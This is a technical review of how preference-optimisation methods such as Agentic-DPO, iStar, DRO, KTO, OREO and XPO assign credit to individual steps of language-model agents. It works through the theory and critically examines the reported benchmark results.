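Enough comparisons of complete runs identify the optimal policy, and therefore every log-ratio. They don't identify the step rewards, because adding differences in potential that cancel over a complete run changes those rewards without changing the totals. In the example, suppose either first choice earns a reward of 1, followed by 1 for LL, −1 for LR and 0 after a first R. The totals and the optimal policy are the same as with a single reward at the end of each path.

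A log-ratio therefore measures credit on the assumption that later choices are optimal, and its value depends on β and the reference policy. With the same utilities, the first L in the example has a score of 0.19 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 0.1, while the first R has scores of −0.24 and −0.86. Zero does not separate good actions from bad ones, because the reference policy's own actions have negative scores on average. The scores are most reliable for comparing actions available in the same state.

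*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines an action's credit by an experiment. The experimenter restores the state just before the action, continues the episode with that action and with an alternative, and takes the difference in average reward. Both branches must use the same policy and scoring rule afterwards. If the restoration is exact, this difference is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under those conditions. Zhang treats both log-ratios and the scores of trained judges as proxies until someone has checked them against such continuations.

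Even an unlimited number of transcripts can be insufficient to determine an action's effect. Suppose a booking system is in one of two hidden states with equal probability. An expert who knows the state picks action A in one and action B in the other, and every run succeeds. The transcripts would be the same whether A works in both states and B in only one, or B works in both and A in only one. But A's effect on the success rate relative to B is +0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Zhang proves the general result with a similar construction, which requires an expert whose choices depend on information missing from the transcript. Runs sampled from a model given only the transcript avoid this particular problem, because the model's choice cannot depend on the hidden state.

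### Early experiments on text

Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs of credit assignment in the DPO-trained summariser from their beam-search test. In one Reddit post, a job applicant had given a salary expectation of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary of the post, changed the offer to 250,000 and the position to a management one, and coloured every token by its log-ratio. The incorrect tokens stood out and the others changed little. The second error stood out even though the first was already in the context.

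The paper acknowledges that this is a demonstration on selected examples. Both errors contradict the post, so a model can detect them by comparing the summary with its source. Credit assignment is harder for agents, because an action can look reasonable and still cause a failure ten steps later. The experiment also did not include the untrained model's probabilities for comparison, and these might have picked out the same tokens.

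The beam-search result is also relevant to credit, because the search has to rank unfinished summaries. Rafailov and colleagues note that five beams gave a gain similar to those others had reported from search guided by a separately trained value model. But beam search can also help models without preference training, so the gain is only indirect evidence that the log-ratios had become advantages.

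The starting model also affected the scores. When DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, the average scores of preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them widened. Without fine-tuning, the average showed little trend and the scores of preferred summaries stayed above zero. Scores rose for a robot trained with CPL on a bin-picking task if it had not been fine-tuned first. A negative score on an action in a successful run may therefore reflect the choice of starting model rather than a mistake.

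These experiments date from 2024 and mostly concern short summaries. Later work has used log-ratios to train agents, which is a harder test.

### Two actions from the same state

A more direct way to assign credit is to compare two actions, a and a′, taken in the same state. The identity for the optimal policy gives

β log[ π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] − β log[ π*(a′|s) / π_ref(a′|s) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

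V(s) cancels because it is subtracted from the value of both actions. This also holds in random environments, because Q already averages over the possible next states. The derivation needs no telescoping, and the comparison can stop before the episode ends.

The label has to reflect future value. Annotators who judge only the immediate result will undervalue a search that finds the information needed three steps later. If they judge by one continuation, luck distorts the labels, as it did in the gamble with a one-in-ten chance of winning 10. Labels based on the average of five continuations would raise the trained policy's probability of gambling from 0.440 to 0.570, still short of the optimal 0.622. REFUEL's squared loss avoids this distortion.

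The policy that finishes the episode also affects the label. If the reference policy finishes every run in the two-choice example, the labels give no reason to prefer a first L. Training on such labels improves each decision as if later decisions would stay the same. Reaching the optimal policy would take repeated rounds.

Identical transcripts do not guarantee identical states. Zhang points out that feeding a stored transcript back to a model does not restore the external environment. If the first continuation cancelled a customer's order, the second may start with a different database, so the soft values would differ even though the text is the same.

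Step-DPO, introduced in 2024 for long mathematical reasoning, applies preferences to individual reasoning steps labelled by people or AI systems. Chen and Yuille cite the cost of this labelling as a reason to look for a cheaper alternative. The approach also has a theoretical limit. A step can be correct without making progress towards the answer, so a label for correctness may not reflect the step's value.

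### Agentic-DPO

Chen and Yuille get their labels from expert trajectories. Their method, Agentic-DPO, first fine-tunes the model on these trajectories and keeps a frozen copy as the reference policy. Training then proceeds in five rounds:

1. At each sampled state from an expert run, the current model proposes four actions.
2. The method discards any proposal that it cannot parse or that makes the same decision as the expert.
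3. From the rest, it takes the proposal to which the model gives the highest probability. If none remain, it skips the state.
4. The model trains on these pairs, with the expert's action preferred.

The method never carries out the proposed action, which saves computation but leaves the preference label unchecked. It assumes that the expert's action is better than any different action. This is reasonable when the model has chosen the wrong tool, but an assistant can often look up a customer equally well by email or by name, and training would then suppress a valid choice. Because the label always prefers the expert's action, nothing in the data limits how far the suppression goes.

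The loss also scales β by action length:

β_eff = β / √( max(|a⁺|, |a⁻|) ),  with β = 0.008,

where |a⁺| and |a⁻| are the numbers of tokens in the expert's action and the model's. Both actions in a pair share this coefficient, so V(s) still cancels. For a 25-token action, β_eff is 0.0016, and a score gap of 1 would require a log-ratio gap of 625. At any realistic gap, the weight in the gradient stays close to one half. The loss therefore pushes the two probabilities apart at an almost constant rate, and its log-ratios should not be read as estimates of the advantage.

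Chen and Yuille restrain the policy mainly with a supervised loss on the expert's actions, which they keep throughout training. They prove that this loss and the preference loss do not oppose each other at the start. If the rejected actions are ordinary samples from the reference policy, the gradients of the two losses with respect to the logits point in the same direction. If the rejected actions are instead the most probable mistakes, a small step still brings the policy closer to the expert.

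A third component varies the format. The same tool call may appear with a different tool name or layout. Both actions always share the same format, so that the model learns the decision and not the wording. Some contexts also contain an inserted mistake and its correction. The table shows success rates in per cent for the smallest and largest models, averaged over three seeds. StableToolBench tests tool calls, and Mind2Web tests single steps on websites.

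| Model and method | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, supervised fine-tuning | 57.1 | 18.0 | 35.4 |
| 2B, fine-tuning with varied formats | 83.4 | 22.1 | 42.1 |
| 2B, ETO | 85.3 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 2B, Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 35.2 | 52.3 |
| 9B, supervised fine-tuning | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| 9B, fine-tuning with varied formats | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| 9B, ETO | 92.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
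| 9B, Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

The comparison with varied-format fine-tuning is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the preference pairs. On StableToolBench, the formats account for most of the gain. On the other two benchmarks, the preference pairs matter more, adding 18 points on τ-bench and 12 on Mind2Web with the larger model. The τ-bench figures need some caution because Chen and Yuille trained on released retail trajectories and tested on the released retail tasks, and they do not describe a split between them.

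Without the initial fine-tuning, the method's accuracy on StableToolBench was zero because the model's output stopped following the required format. Dropping the supervised loss during preference training lowered the 2B model's accuracy from 90.9% to 72.5%. Sampling more than four proposals per state brought little benefit, which suggests that one plausible mistake is enough. The method also slightly raised the score of a 9B model, trained on a different tool-use dataset, on an unfamiliar benchmark of live function calls, from 56.1% to 57.2%, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 51.5%.

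Agentic-DPO trains only in states the expert visited. Once the agent makes a mistake of its own, it may enter states the data doesn't cover, and the inserted mistakes only partly make up for this.

### Pairing steps by position

Labelling individual actions is slow, so some methods ask people to compare whole runs and then spread the label over the steps. They pair the actions at the same position in each run. After the runs diverge, these actions come from different states, and the gap between their values is

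Q(s_t^w, a_t^w) − Q(s_t^l, a_t^l) = β ℓ_t^w − β ℓ_t^l + V(s_t^w) − V(s_t^l),

where ℓ_t is the log-ratio of the action at step t. The difference between the soft values remains.

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) uses this pairing for diffusion policies, which produce a robot's movement by refining random noise in a fixed number of steps. Each refinement has a known probability, so a movement's log-ratio is the sum of its refinements' log-ratios. The derivation begins correctly with two movements from one state, where V cancels. The paper defines the state to include the initial noise, so V cancels exactly only if both movements start from the same noise.

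To use labels on complete runs, Vatsa and colleagues assume that each action in the preferred run is likely to be better than the action at the same position in the other run. Each position then gets its own logistic loss. If "better" means a higher advantage, the log-ratios are the right quantities to compare and no value term is missing. Their derivation starts from advantages but switches to action values on the grounds that V cancels, which is true only when both actions are taken in the same state.

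The robot arm from the discussion of clips shows the difference. Suppose that at one step the preferred run has the cup near the shelf and lifts it steadily, while the other run still has the cup on the table and grips it firmly. Both actions are the best available in their states, and both have a score of 0.566. Their action values are 6 and 3, but the gap comes entirely from the states. A loss that attributes the gap to the actions will make the firm grip less likely, although the robot needs that grip to get the cup to the shelf. When one run gets ahead early, this error can occur at every later step.

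The separate losses also overstate how strong the preference is. If people prefer one ten-step run to another 73% of the time, the summed loss fits a total gap of 1. With ten separate losses, each step can fit a gap of 1, so the total is 10, which would imply near-certain preference. This is similar to dividing β by the number of steps.

RoDiF adds a modified loss meant to tolerate wrong labels, and Vatsa and colleagues report strong performance with 30% of the labels corrupted. The loss may also help with the pairing, since a correct label on a run can still be wrong for some of its steps. However, it doesn't estimate the missing values, and the errors in the step labels are systematic.

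### Placeholders in phone tasks

When two runs differ in length, some actions in the longer run have no counterpart in the shorter one, so Lin and colleagues use "no action" placeholders in their trajectory-induced preference optimisation for phone agents. If a placeholder falls in the preferred run, an ordinary step loss trains the agent to output "no action" at that point. Setting the placeholder's score to zero removes the gradient.

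Even with placeholders removed, the two actions in a pair can still come from different states. The loss uses one context for both actions, so V cancels in the formula. But if one run has refused a permission and the other has granted it, their later actions are taken on different screens. Evaluating both on one screen can mean comparing a sensible action with one that is impossible there.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model and paired runs for 151 tasks. Ignoring placeholders without weighting the steps raised compliance with the user's preferences by only 3.6 points over DPO, compared with 14.3 for the full method. The untrained model also scored higher than DPO on this measure, at 40.7, because it took many convenient but risky actions regardless of who the user was. The benefit of training is clearer in a separate score for actions that went against the user's preferences,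 which fell from 83.7 for the untrained model to 30.7 with DPO and 22.7 with the full method.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the agent behaved differently for the two kinds of user, and the success rate rose from 59.3% with DPO to 66.7%. These percentages fit a test set of 27 tasks, which would make the improvement two tasks.

### Trajectories, steps and groups together

In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that labels on whole runs are stable but vague, while labels on single steps are precise but noisy when each depends on only a few continuations. Their method, hierarchical preference learning (HPL), combines comparisons at both lengths and adds a loss on groups of consecutive actions, such as those needed to take an apple from a fridge.

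The trajectory loss compares an expert run with a worse run by the fine-tuned model. For the step loss, the model takes over from the expert at some point and finishes the task, and the loss compares the rest of the two runs. Despite its name, the step loss is the trajectory loss with a later start. The value function V cancels at the state where the two runs split and is zero at the end of both, so the loss is exact in a deterministic environment.

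The group loss compares a group of consecutive expert actions with an equally long group sampled from the same state. V cancels at the start because the state is shared, but it may differ at the end. In a deterministic environment, the loss is still correct if the label counts the value of the final state, because a group's score equals its reward plus the change in value. This holds even if the groups differ in length. HPL always labels the expert's group as preferred, but it also estimates the value of each final state by running the reference policy from there to the end of the task five times, and uses these estimates to filter the pairs and order them from easy to hard. Training begins with short groups whose estimated values are far apart, and later adds longer groups and pairs with closer values.

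Gao and colleagues tested HPL with Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode-SQL, a benchmark of database queries. IPR, one of the baselines, takes its step labels from sampled continuations. The table gives the average of six scores, over three seeds.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| ETO (whole runs) | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| IPR (steps) | 55.5 | 63.8 |
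| HPL, groups of three actions | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| HPL, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 59.4 | 67.3 |

ETO and IPR performed almost equally, so step comparisons alone made little difference here. HPL's advantage was larger, but with the 7B model it came mainly from ALFWorld. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, HPL with GPT-4o's groups reached 82.6%, against 72.6% for ETO. On WebShop and the database queries, its success rate was only 1.5 to 2 points higher.

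The ordering of the pairs accounts for a large part of the gain. In a separate ablation with the 7B model, full HPL averaged 67.8, compared with 65.3 when training mixed all the pairs from the start. Ordering by length alone gave 66.7, and ordering by difficulty alone gave 66.9.

Removing any of HPL's three preference losses reduced performance, and removing the group loss reduced it most. Gao and colleagues conclude that groups are the main reason HPL works. However, removing the group loss also removes a large set of training pairs and the easy-to-hard ordering, which only that loss uses. A fairer test would give all three losses the same number of pairs and the same kind of schedule.

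HPL's theoretical claim is also hard to apply to these tasks. It states that groups of a suitable length k < T can greatly reduce variance while adding a bias of at most ε. The required length is

k = ⌈ log_γ( (1 − γ) ε / (2 β R_max) ) ⌉,

where R_max is the largest possible reward. Gao and colleagues describe their benchmarks as having γ close to 1. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and β = R_max = 1, the formula gives a group of 757 actions, far longer than an ALFWorld or WebShop episode. Scaling the rewards down would shorten the group, but would also make the same ε larger relative to the rewards. The result therefore does not explain why groups of three actions helped.

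### Log-ratios as step rewards

Agents trained by reinforcement learning face the same credit problem when the only reward comes at the end. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, address it by using trajectory-level DPO to train a scoring model, which never acts in the environment. Their method, iStar, repeats the following steps:

1. The agent attempts a task several times, and a checker or judge scores the results.
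2. The scoring model trains on pairs of better and worse runs with the summed loss. Its reference policy is the agent's previous version.
3. Each action receives β times its log-ratio between the scoring model and the previous version of the agent.
4. The method rescales these step scores within the group of runs and adds a multiple of them to the usual advantage based on the final result.
5. The agent updates on the combined advantage.

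Liu and colleagues call the log-ratio a reward but use it as an advantage, without summing the scores of later steps. This agrees with the theory, because an advantage already includes expected future reward. The rescaling is also useful, because the raw scores can lack a natural scale. On WebShop, for example, a success always ranks above a failure, so the labels set no upper limit on the score gap.

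Their theoretical claim is that the scoring model's loss is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model with a reward for each step. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the rewards credit the right actions, because any sum of log-ratios over a run is a sum of step terms. In the two-choice example, the policy that gave all its credit to the first choice would also satisfy the claim. Identifying the true advantages would require enough varied comparisons. The derivation also leaves out the transition-noise term.

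The main tests used 7-billion-parameter models on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot undo some mistakes. RLOO resembles GRPO but compares each run with the average of the others in its group. PRIME uses log-ratios as rewards for individual tokens, and GiGPO compares actions that different runs took in identical states. The figures are success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over three seeds.

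| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

iStar clearly outperforms RLOO on both tasks. Its lead over GiGPO is convincing on VisualSokoban but within the variation between seeds on WebShop. iStar also matched RLOO's WebShop score in about half the training steps, although each step takes extra compute to train a second model.

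An ablation with one seed compared different ways of using the scores.

| Training signal | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| With the puzzle's built-in step rewards | – | 87.5 |
| With step scores added to the final reward | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| With a score for each token | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

This is a harder test of log-ratio credit than the coloured summaries. Training with token scores worked better than training on the final result alone, so the scores contained useful information, but scores for complete actions helped more. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in token-level rewards over long runs. Their experiments show that the scores help training, but not how accurately the scores measure each action's effect, because they did not compare the scores with the results of continuing from restored states.

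The paper also tests iStar on SOTOPIA conversations, where the other speaker's replies can vary and the missing noise term could matter. On the hard scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B's goal rating rose from 7.92 with GRPO to 8.06 with iStar when it talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or relative gains of about 2% and 7%.

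## Objectives without pairs, where the value term must be learned

Much of the feedback on agents does not come in pairs. A customer rates one conversation, or a checker marks one attempt as failed, and nobody runs the same task again for comparison. In a deterministic environment, the rating r(τ) of a complete run then has to satisfy the telescoped identity by itself:

r(τ) = S(τ) + V(s_0),

where S(τ) is the trajectory score. There is no second run with the same V(s_0) to subtract, so a training method has to learn this value, approximate it or accept the error.

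### Direct reward optimisation

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, learn the value. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), trains a policy and a value network together by minimising the squared error in the identity:

L(π, V) = ½ E[ ( r(τ) − V(s_0) − S(τ) )² ].

The paper states this loss for single responses, where S is β times one log-ratio. If the data come from any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy, the optimal policy and its soft value are the only pair with zero loss. This is because zero loss fixes every probability at π_ref exp((r − V)/β), and these probabilities sum to one for only one value of V. Training can therefore adjust the two networks without enforcing the relation between them.

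An appendix to the paper writes the identity as S − V = r, but it should be S + V = r. In the first timetable example, the concise answer had a reward of 2, a score of 0.86 and a soft value of 1.14, so S + V gives the correct reward, while S − V gives −0.28. The error is harmless because the appendix then subtracts one response's reward from another's, and V cancels with either sign. The loss has the correct sign.

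### What a wrong value does

In the two-choice example, V(s_0) is 1.240, and the optimal policy's scores are 0.760 for LL and −1.240 for LR. Suppose the policy is already optimal but the value network outputs 0.740. The residual r − V − S is then 0.5 for every run. A training step changes the log-probability of each action in a run in proportion to the run's residual, so each run's update raises the log-probabilities of both its actions, even for LR, which has a rating of 0. If the network outputs 1.740, every residual is −0.5, and each run's update lowers those log-probabilities, even for LL.

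Two ratings for the same prompt remove the error. Subtracting the residual of LR from that of LL gives

(2 − V − 0.760) − (0 − V + 1.240) = 0

for any V. Richemond and colleagues obtain a loss of this kind by replacing V with its best value for the current policy. It is the squared difference that REFUEL uses, but it requires the second response that single ratings lack.

The pushes partly offset each other because the probabilities of the four paths must sum to one. If the data contain each path equally often and V stays at 0.740, the probability of LL ends at 0.443 instead of 0.534, which is closer to the reference policy. If V stays at 1.740, it ends at 0.677, as if β were smaller. With only one recorded run per prompt, no other run from that prompt offsets the push, and the result depends on how the network generalises.

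Reinforcement learning often subtracts a value estimate, V, from the reward to reduce noise. An error in V does not change the average gradient when the policy generates its own training runs, but it does in DRO, which learns from a fixed dataset. Richemond and colleagues also bound how much this error can worsen the final policy. The bound is proportional to the error in V, inversely proportional to β, and smaller where the trained policy resembles the one that produced the data.

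### DRO's experiments

The experiments tested DRO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses to single prompts, using two sizes of T5, an older family of language models. The only baselines were the supervised fine-tuned model and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each response. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged the outputs. The table gives win rates in per cent.

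| Model size | DRO against fine-tuned model | KTO against fine-tuned model | DRO against KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 78.9 | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| 3 billion parameters | 81.5 | 78.2 | 57.5 |

DRO's lead over KTO is much larger than the standard deviation of about one point, but the experimental setup favoured DRO. DRO trained on the numerical scores, whereas KTO received only a label for whether each score was above its batch average. Such a label can also reflect how easy the prompt was. KTO did best at the largest of the three values of β tried, so a wider search might have improved its results.

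The ablations provide better evidence that the value term matters. In shorter training runs with the smaller model, DRO won 76.6% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model when V could vary between inputs and 72.1% when V was a single number for the whole batch. Putting the policy and the varying value in one network cut the win rate to 55.5%. A version without a value network, which minimises the variance of r − S across a batch of different prompts, also beat the fine-tuned model but did worse than full DRO. All of these experiments were single-turn.

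### A reference point instead of a value

KTO avoids learning V. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Xiong and colleagues extend the method to several turns as M-KTO. With λ₊ and λ₋ as weights for desirable and undesirable runs, M-KTO minimises the average of

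λ₊ [ 1 − σ( S(τ) − β z_0 ) ]  for a desirable run,

λ₋ [ 1 − σ( β z_0 − S(τ) ) ]  for an undesirable run.

The reference point z_0 is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, summed over the steps of a run and averaged over prompts. (The formula printed in the M-KTO paper multiplies the log-ratios by β twice and z_0 only once. The version here scales both once, as KTO does.)

The soft value explains why a KL divergence could work. When the optimal policy generates the runs, their average score from a given start state is β times the divergence, and it also equals their average return minus V(s_0). Subtracting this average from a run's score therefore gives

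S(τ) − β KL(s_0) = r(τ) − average return from s_0,

and V(s_0) is gone. In the two-choice example, the divergence is 0.222 and the average return is 1.462. LL is 0.538 above the reference point on either side of the equation.

This works only if each prompt has its own divergence. M-KTO uses one average for all prompts, as does KTO as stated in *MR-Align* (2025), a paper on factual accuracy in reasoning models. Implementations estimate the reference point from mismatched prompts and outputs within a batch, according to *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another preference loss. A shared reference point cannot represent differences in difficulty between tasks. If every run succeeds on an easy task and every run fails on a hard one, M-KTO raises the probability of the easy task's runs and lowers that of the hard task's runs, although no action affected the outcome. DRO can assign the easy task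 a value of 1 and the hard task a value of 0, and leave the policy unchanged.

M-KTO also discards the size of a rating, and its gradient shrinks as the score moves away from the reference point in either direction. With λ = 1, the gradient's weight is 0.25 at the reference point but only 0.018 when the score is 4 away. A successful run with a very low score therefore hardly changes the policy, whereas DPO gives a badly misordered pair nearly full weight. This protects the policy from some wrong labels but can also keep it from learning from difficult successes.

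In all eight comparisons on the mathematics tasks used for M-DPO, M-KTO beat a single-turn version of KTO that did not mask the interpreter's messages, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. M-DPO scored higher than M-KTO in six of the eight, by up to 1.8 points. The weakness with task difficulty was unlikely to appear, because the training data contained one correct and one incorrect attempt for each problem. Ratings collected from users would not be balanced like this. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that this did not depend on the data coming from a preference dataset.

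### A value at every state

DRO applies the identity once per run, but it holds from every state along the way:

V(s_t) = Σ_{i=t}^{T−1} r(s_i, a_i) − β Σ_{i=t}^{T−1} log[ π*(a_i|s_i) / π_ref(a_i|s_i) ].

Path consistency learning (Nachum and colleagues, 2017) trains a policy and a value function to satisfy conditions of this kind along stretches of a trajectory. The 2017 version rewarded randomness in the policy instead of penalising departure from a reference policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models as offline reasoning optimisation (OREO). Inverse preference learning also learns values, but it needs comparisons, whereas OREO trains on individual runs with a reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer.

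OREO squares the error in the identity at every step and averages the squares over the run. The value loss adjusts V(s_t). The policy loss at step t adjusts only the log-ratio of a_t and treats the log-ratios of later actions as constants. Otherwise the last action would enter the squared terms for all T steps and the first action only one. A KL penalty stabilises training but pulls the policy away from the solution of the original objective. A variant that applies the policy loss only at s_0 is close to DRO for whole trajectories.

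The two-choice example shows how credit moves backwards. Suppose the data contain all four paths equally often and the policy starts as the reference policy. The average return is 1 from every state, so the fitted values are all 1. LL then has a residual of 1 at both steps and LR has −1. These residuals cancel for the first L, which both paths share, but after it they make L more likely and R less likely. As the log-ratios of those second choices approach 0.566 and −1.434, the fitted value of L rises from 1 to 1.434. The residual for choosing L first is then 0.434 higher than for choosing R, so the policy begins to prefer L. Although the data still come from the reference policy, which chooses at random after L, OREO recovers the value of choosing well because it subtracts the new log-ratios before averaging.

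Enough varied comparisons of complete runs determine every log-ratio, so DPO can assign credit to steps. Wang and colleagues go too far in arguing that it cannot because it applies the identity only to complete runs. OREO uses the same final reward at every step and gets no extra labels. Its advantage is that its value network can use many similar transcripts to learn which situations usually lead to success.

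Values at intermediate states also help when the environment responds at random, although the paper assumes deterministic transitions. When the timetable assistant accurately reports a cancelled train and the user gives a low rating, OREO compares the report with the value of the state after the cancellation appeared. That value is already low, so training need not make the report less likely. The tool call is still penalised for the cancellation, but good and bad outcomes average out over many runs. The optimal policy and values therefore remain a stationary point of OREO's losses, apart from the effect of the extra KL penalty. M-DPO would need a separate value margin to achieve this.

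The main drawback is having to train a second network to estimate value at every state. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, notes that OREO's computation grows with trajectory length and with the work of training the value model. However, the value network can also guide a search after training. For mathematics, OREO runs a beam search over reasoning steps and ranks the partial solutions by value. In household tasks, where it cannot predict the environment's response, it samples several actions and takes the one with the highest value.

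Wang and colleagues report that OREO beat DPO, KTO and fine-tuning on successful runs on mathematics and ALFWorld's household tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of the MATH test problems after training only on the original training set. Guiding the search with the value network improved accuracy on MATH by up to 17.9% relative to always choosing the most probable token. Repeated rounds of data collection continued to improve OREO, while fine-tuning on successful runs showed signs of levelling off.

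### Using the cancelled value to explore

V(s_0) can help decide which runs to try next, even when pairs are available and it cancels from the loss. DPO learns little about actions that never appear in its data, and collecting new pairs from the current policy may not solve this. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one decision and two actions, in which the reference policy rarely takes the better action. With a fixed positive probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for up to ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

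Their method, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), adds one term to the summed DPO loss:

α Σ_i log π(τ̃_i),

where log π(τ̃_i) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the policy's actions in run i. The coefficient α is positive, and each τ̃_i is a run sampled from the reference policy. In each round, people or a preference model compare one such run with a run from the current policy. Sampling both from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration.

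The term works because the identity rearranges to V(s_0) = r(τ) − S(τ). The reward and the reference policy's probabilities are fixed, so lowering log π on reference runs raises the value that the policy implies for the start state. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favours the one that implies the highest attainable value. In reinforcement learning this is called optimism, where the learner acts as if uncertain options are good and corrects the policy if they turn out badly. In the two-action problem, the extra term moves probability from the familiar action to the rare one, which produces the missing comparisons.

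Xie and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, the best policy found falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to

(V_max + R_max) e^{2R_max} √( C log(|Π|T/δ) log²(T) / T ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. R_max is the largest possible return, V_max bounds the size of any trajectory score, and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. C measures how well a single distribution over runs could cover the behaviour of all these policies. The number of rounds needed for a shortfall of ε therefore grows roughly as C log|Π| / ε², without the exponential dependence on 1/β.

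The guarantee assumes that the set of policies contains the optimal one, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that training finds the exact minimum in each round. The last assumption is hard to meet because the extra term makes the optimisation problem non-convex. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of returns, which contributes a factor of about 22,000 when R_max = 5. Xie and colleagues attribute this growth to the Bradley–Terry model.

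Transitions must also be deterministic, although the start state can be random and the agent need not know the dynamics in advance. If transitions are random, r(τ) − S(τ) contains transition noise as well as V(s_0), so the policy's log-probabilities no longer give the start state's value on each run.

In a small test on single responses, XPO and iterative DPO were each used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model for three rounds. XPO's win rate was 27.2% on Arena-Hard and 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.9% and 27.3% for iterative DPO. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift win rates on these benchmarks by 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance.
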